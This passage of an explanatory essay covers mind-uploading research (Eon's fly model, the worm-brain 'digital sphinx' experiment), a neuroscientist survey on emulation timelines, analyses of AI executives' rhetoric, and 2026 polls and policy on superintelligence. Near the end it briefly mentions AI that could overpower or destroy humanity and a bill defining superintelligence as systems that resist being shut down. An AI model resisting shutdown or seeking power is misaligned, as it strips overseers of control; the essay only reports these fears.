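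Andregg stood by the word "uploaded". He told The Verge that uploading comes in levels, that his fly was a "minimum viable product" of an uploaded animal, and that he thought it was conscious in a limited sense. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that if any model based on real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's brain model was one before Eon used it, and so were many others. The word would then no longer single out what people hope for when they talk about uploading themselves.

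The Carboncopies Foundation proposes stricter tests. The model's neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, both during a task and without one. An upload should also carry the memories of one individual. Eon's fly could not pass the memory test because its brain, visual system and body came from different animals. The brain's wiring came from a single female fly, but nobody knew what she had learned, so nobody could check whether the model remembered it.

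The Verge reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Researchers have mapped about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain, and mapping the rest would cost about $7 billion at today's prices. The scale of the remaining work alone makes the plan implausible.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested the objection with an experiment. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, she and her colleagues posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, about a virtual fly with the brain of a worm. The worm has 302 neurons and no legs, so it doesn't need a command to walk.

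The team built a network from the worm's connectome and left its wiring fixed. They then added two artificial neural networks as go-betweens. One turned the virtual fly's sensations into input for the worm's neurons, and the other turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The team trained both go-betweens by trial and error, rewarding them when the virtual fly moved like a real one. After training, the fly walked. The team argues that a realistic walk is no evidence of a realistic brain, because the go-betweens can learn to do whatever the brain does not.

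The preprint's three reviewers for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but had reservations about the experiment. Brunton and her colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they had not tried one. One reviewer asked them to test one, along with a shuffled version of the worm's wiring. Without these tests, nobody can tell whether the worm's brain contributed anything.

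Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and walking is rhythmic too, so the go-between networks may have found a useful rhythm in the worm's neurons. A reviewer who raised this possibility doubted that the model was as meaningless as the team supposed, and suspected that a worm's brain would do worse at tasks such as navigating by sight. The reviewer also asked how anyone could have recognised the model as nonsense without already knowing that the brain came from a worm. This is the hardest problem the experiment raises, because a researcher with a subtly wrong fly brain would not know beforehand that it was wrong.

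The sphinx is also less like Eon's system than the publicity suggested. The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same sort of training to join its parts, whereas Eon Systems writes that its engineers set the links between brain and body by hand and slightly modified existing walking programs. The sphinx therefore does not reproduce Eon's method, but it does support the more general criticism that a capable body can make a poor brain look good, which applies to both systems.

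The better evidence for the fly model is still Shiu and colleagues' work from before Eon became publicly known. They predicted what would happen when particular neurons were silent or active, then checked the predictions in living flies. A model that got the brain wrong would be unlikely to pass many such tests. The new male map should make harder tests possible, because it includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. Januszewski and Jain also describe an early dataset that combines the activity and the wiring of the same zebrafish larva, a combination modellers have rarely had for any animal.

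### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) is the largest survey on the subject. It covered 312 neuroscientists, not only people who work on emulation, between August and October 2024. The researchers wrote to 273 people who had published on the physical traces of memory, of whom 12.1 per cent responded, and to 3,830 people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference, of whom 7.3 per cent responded. They paid people in the first group $75 each for finishing, and those in the second $20.

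About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strength. Respondents agreed much less about whether anyone could read a memory from a brain that had stopped working. The survey asked them to imagine an animal's brain perfectly preserved with chemical fixatives and extreme cold, the method behind Nectome's offer to its customers. The median estimate of the chance that such a brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41 per cent.

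The neuroscientists' answers clustered near 10 per cent and near 75 per cent, so the median does not describe a typical view. The median was 30 per cent among the memory researchers and 50 per cent in the conference group, but there were so few memory researchers that the difference could be due to chance.

The survey also asked about a full emulation that would behave as the original animal did, memories included. The median estimate of the chance that scientists could in theory build one was 40 per cent if they had only the preserved brain and general knowledge of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from the animal's brain cells while it was alive. Nobody can make such recordings across a whole human brain, so the lower figure is the relevant one for people.

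The median neuroscientist surveyed expected an emulated worm by about 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the Singularity. The median estimates for a mouse and a human were about 2065 and 2125. The range for a human was wide, with a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. The dates are coarse because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

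There are reasons to treat all these figures cautiously. More than nine in ten of the people invited did not respond. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have kept uploading enthusiasts from responding in disproportionate numbers, but about a quarter of those who started did not finish. They were similar to the others in age and education, but nobody knows whether they held similar opinions. Two of the three researchers work for organisations with an interest in brain preservation. Emil Kendziorra is at the European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland ("biostasis" is another word for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of revival), and Andrew McKenzie is at Apex Neuroscience in Oregon, which works on preserving brains. This gives them a reason to prefer high estimates, although the wording of the questions is public and the published answers include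 many low ones.

Experts' dates can be too early or too late, and these predate two more years of progress in AI. Better software is already making brain maps cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a more optimistic outlook for small animals than the survey, and suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. But its main finding is that the field lacks experimental data more than it lacks computers or algorithms. Researchers still have to keep the animals alive, record their neurons and slice their brains, and software can speed up only some of that work.

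If the median date is roughly right, someone who is 25 in 2026 would have to live to 124 to see the first human emulation, longer than anyone on record has lived. For most people now alive, uploading would depend on a technician preserving their brain soon after death and an institution storing it for about a century. The survey's estimates were for perfectly preserved brains. Real brains begin to deteriorate when the blood stops flowing, often hours before anyone could preserve them, and the survey included no question about their chances.

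## How the story is worded and how audiences respond

People are much more likely to come across the story in a film, a news report or an essay by the head of an AI company than in a survey of neuroscientists. Some researchers have analysed the wording of such texts, and pollsters have asked the public about intelligent machines and living forever. Measuring how a particular wording affects readers is a separate and harder task.

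### What executives write

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 essays, articles and book chapters published between 2017 and 2025 by seven technology leaders, including Altman, Andreessen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed certain attitudes to technology, counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave some labels double weight. A sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all would get two labels, one for expecting a utopia and one for treating technology as the engine of progress. These two labels were the most common, and ten of the 14 texts had both.

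The second label covers anyone who treats technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so the ten texts don't necessarily all call a utopia inevitable. For example, a historian can think vaccines are the main reason people live longer without thinking their invention was inevitable.

Pérez-Urbina also analyses, phrase by phrase, a passage from "The Intelligence Age", an essay Altman published in September 2024. Altman first promises "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree", with everyone's life better than anyone's is now. Pérez-Urbina points out that by using "shared" and "everyone", Altman answers in advance the objection that AI will make inequality worse. Altman then compresses history into one long sentence, in which thousands of years of "compounding" discovery teach people to melt sand, make chips and build AI, so that AI looks like the natural end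 of all human effort. He ends by saying this may be "the most consequential fact about all of history so far". Pérez-Urbina concludes that the passage presents AI as inevitable and so helps to justify the money companies spend on it.

The long sentence does leave out every wrong turn and every decision that somebody could have made differently. But Altman also hedges, writing that prosperity "can" come and that the fact "may" prove consequential, and calling his version of history "narrow". Pérez-Urbina thinks the confident tone outweighs these words, but another reader could reasonably disagree. Researchers usually guard against this by having a second person label the texts independently and comparing the results, but Pérez-Urbina reports no such check.

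The finding on risk is firmer. In thirteen of the 14 texts, the writer admits some danger and then justifies it, plays it down or offers a solution, often more technology. In the other, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen admits no danger. Pérez-Urbina also found that five of the seven leaders became more enthusiastic over time, but with only two texts from each, the change may just reflect the occasion. Pichai, for example, wrote about regulation in 2020 and about an innovation summit in 2025.

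Rehak, whose review covers about a dozen common claims about AI, objects to a different habit of wording. People say that AI takes jobs away, although managers decide to cut them. Rehak argues that if AI sounds like a force of nature, nobody asks the managers for their reasons. The argument rests on examples and theory, without a sample of texts or data on readers, but it fits Altman's passage, where "we" invent the technology and no company appears.

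The fearful version has had less of this attention. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared Andreessen's manifesto with a text from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one from DAIR, Gebru's institute. They judged all three to be deterministic, because each presents a future that will arrive unless people adopt the writer's remedy. This stretches the word too far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to be able to switch off AI development, so it must think that development can be stopped. By the same standard, a doctor who warns a patient that they will die without antibiotics would be a determinist. One text per camp is also a very small sample.

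### Hopes and their matching fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, surveyed a much larger body of writing, 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope for a much longer life is paired with the fear of losing one's identity, which they call "inhumanity". The promise of uploading and the doubt about whether the upload is still Dave are an example of this pair. In their scheme, control separates the hope from the fear. For example, people want machines that give them power over others, but fear that the machines will turn on them.

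The categories are the researchers' own and can't show how many people share the hopes or fears. To find out, Cave and Dihal surveyed the public with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots* reports the survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Respondents who had heard of AI read one sentence for each of the eight hopes and fears and rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

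| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
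| Strengthen the military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

More than a decade after the BBC film, the fearful version was over twice as well known in Britain as the hope of living forever. Only living forever and an easier life excited more people than they worried. The result for living forever is hard to interpret, because the full sentence was "AI might revolutionise medicine, treatment and drugs so that we could live forever." Someone who wanted better medicine but not immortality could have given it a 9.

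Surveys that ask directly about a longer life, with no mention of computers, find less enthusiasm. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would have treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said no, although 68 per cent thought that most other people would say yes. Their median ideal lifespan was 90. In a 2021 study, Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 American adults whether they would take a treatment that would let them live forever. A third said yes, 42 per cent said no, and the rest were unsure.

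### Who approves of mind uploading

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo, at the University of Helsinki, and his colleagues have studied reactions to uploading itself. Their participants read a short story in which injected machines, rather than a surgeon, perform a version of Moravec's operation on a scientist. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. The participants then rate statements about him, such as that his action should be illegal.

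*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) describes four studies with a total of 952 people. In the first, with 268 Americans, people who were more religious or cared more about moral purity condemned the scientist more, and science fiction fans condemned him less. These three traits together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers. People with a taste for rational thinking also tended to approve more, but this link disappeared once the researchers took purity into account. The results for purity and science fiction held up in a second study in Finland, but the result for religion did not once the researchers took other moral attitudes into account.

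The Finnish study also randomly assigned its participants, 160 public library visitors, to read one of four versions, in which the scientist had moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no detectable difference. The researchers call the destination irrelevant, but that is too strong, because with about 40 people per version they could have detected only a fairly large effect.

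The link with science fiction is the most relevant to whether stories change minds, but it is only a correlation. Films and novels may have made fans more comfortable with uploading, or people already comfortable with such ideas may have sought out science fiction. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to read science fiction for some time and compare them with people who had not.

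In the remaining studies, people who were anxious about death approved of uploading more, as Kurzweil's promoters might expect. So did people who condemned suicide, perhaps because they thought the scientist had survived. The story encourages that view by saying that he wakes up, so its readers were judging a successful upload rather than a doubtful one. Most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey thought that a person would not survive uploading.

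Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave a version of the same story to 1,007 people and then asked what they thought happens after death. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.58 among those who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered in the scheme of things also approved less. These results weakly support the suggestion that uploading appeals as a substitute for heaven, since all three averages are close to the middle of the scale. Reading the story first might also have affected people's answers about the afterlife. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

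Laakasuo has also found a link between support for mind upload and Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others and to think that the ends justify the means. According to PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, he became curious about the subject because he had spent much of his adult life among transhumanists, whose values struck him as very unusual. All these studies measure whether people approve of someone else's upload, so they don't show how many readers would want to be uploaded themselves.

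### Polls on superintelligence

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about human extinction in autumn 2026, after AI researchers publicly warned that their field might kill everyone. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults by Public First for Politico on 13–15 September. In it, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October Ipsos poll in which 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction.

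A newspaper could truthfully report from these polls that either 63 or 33 per cent of Americans fear extinction. The polls agree quite well if "high" means roughly the same as "significant" and "almost certainly" combined, which total 37 per cent.

Wording matters even more when pollsters ask what to do. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a September poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent favoured a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, and 25 per cent opposed it. Politico's poll the same month found 48 per cent for a pause and 31 per cent for carrying on. Part of the gap comes from the 22 per cent in Politico's poll who did not know. Leaving out the undecided, support was about 73 per cent in the Data for Progress poll and 61 per cent in Politico's.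 Data for Progress had also combined two measures, so a voter who wanted only one had to accept or reject both.

In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted it to stop (*Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News, 2026). They expected it to lead to medical discoveries and thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. These views are compatible with support for a ban on superintelligence, because a person can want AI that finds new drugs without wanting AI that outthinks everyone.

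Opposition to superintelligence also predates the events of 2026. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants more regulation. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63 per cent thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The 2026 figure differs by five points, but the questions were different, so this is not evidence of a trend.

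### Whether "inevitable" makes people give up

These polls do not show a resigned public. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, which they would have little reason to want if they considered the outcome settled.

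But people can want the government to act without feeling able to do anything themselves. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the survey, told a reporter about the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the British survey, 61.8 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said that technology will advance whatever anyone does. Others gave reasons such as being too old, knowing too little, or never having been asked by a politician or a company.

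Cave and colleagues found that this sense of powerlessness did not depend on which of the eight hopes and fears people had heard of. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the story makes people feel powerless, because the survey described all eight as things AI "might" do and did not test the claim that it certainly will.

In the most relevant experiment, from 2012, the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Compared with people who read nothing about the plan's prospects, those who read that the change was definite liked it more, and those who read that it would probably happen, but might not, liked it less. Certainty seems to have encouraged people to accept the law, while a small remaining doubt provoked them to object. If the same applies to AI, the word "inevitable" could strongly affect how people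 respond. But a speed limit is a familiar inconvenience, and people may accept it more easily than their own extinction.

None of the studies of AI and uploading described here compared readers of a version that presents the future as inevitable with readers of one that leaves it open. Pérez-Urbina, who did not measure effects on audiences, calls for experiments of this kind. Researchers could give two groups the same essay, with "will" in one copy and "could" in the other, and count how many people in each group sign a petition. Until someone reports such a result, the claim that inevitability framing makes people resigned about AI remains a reasonable guess.

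### What officials did with the words

The clearest case of the story reaching a senior official dates from June 2023. Less than two weeks after Altman, Hinton and others signed the statement on extinction, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that alarm bells about AI were "deafening" and loudest from its developers. Fisher and Severini read his speech as a direct response to the statement. They note that he presented the warning as the view of experts in general, although experts were deeply divided. He also strengthened the warning by saying the signatories had declared AI a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war", when they had written that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

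The statement's effect on what the UN did is harder to show. Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, but he had said in 2020 that he intended to create one. The statement may have led him to act sooner. In 2024 the body advised against creating an international AI agency for the time being, although Guterres had welcomed the idea in June 2023.

National policies are harder still to trace to the story. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all describe AI as inevitable. They also see the story's assumption that more computing always means more danger in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set extra duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But regulators may have chosen computing power because it is easy to measure.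 Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing them.

In 2026 the American government adopted the story's vocabulary. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports, wherever the law allows. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) attributes the name to Trump's effort to rebrand AI.

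Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, so his use of the word is no sign that he accepts Good's argument or Bostrom's. Clayton's stated concern is competition. He said "the risk of not being first is high," which is much how Vinge predicted governments would reason. The force may still take the dangers seriously, since its task includes examining them, but its name is not evidence that it does.

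The new usage will make polling harder, because anyone who asks Americans in 2027 whether they support superintelligence will have to explain which kind. Under Trump's order, a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms counts as Super Intelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw superintelligence, meaning systems that surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. Rehak had already complained that officials call almost any software "AI", citing a 2022 German report that found conventional programs under that label in public offices.
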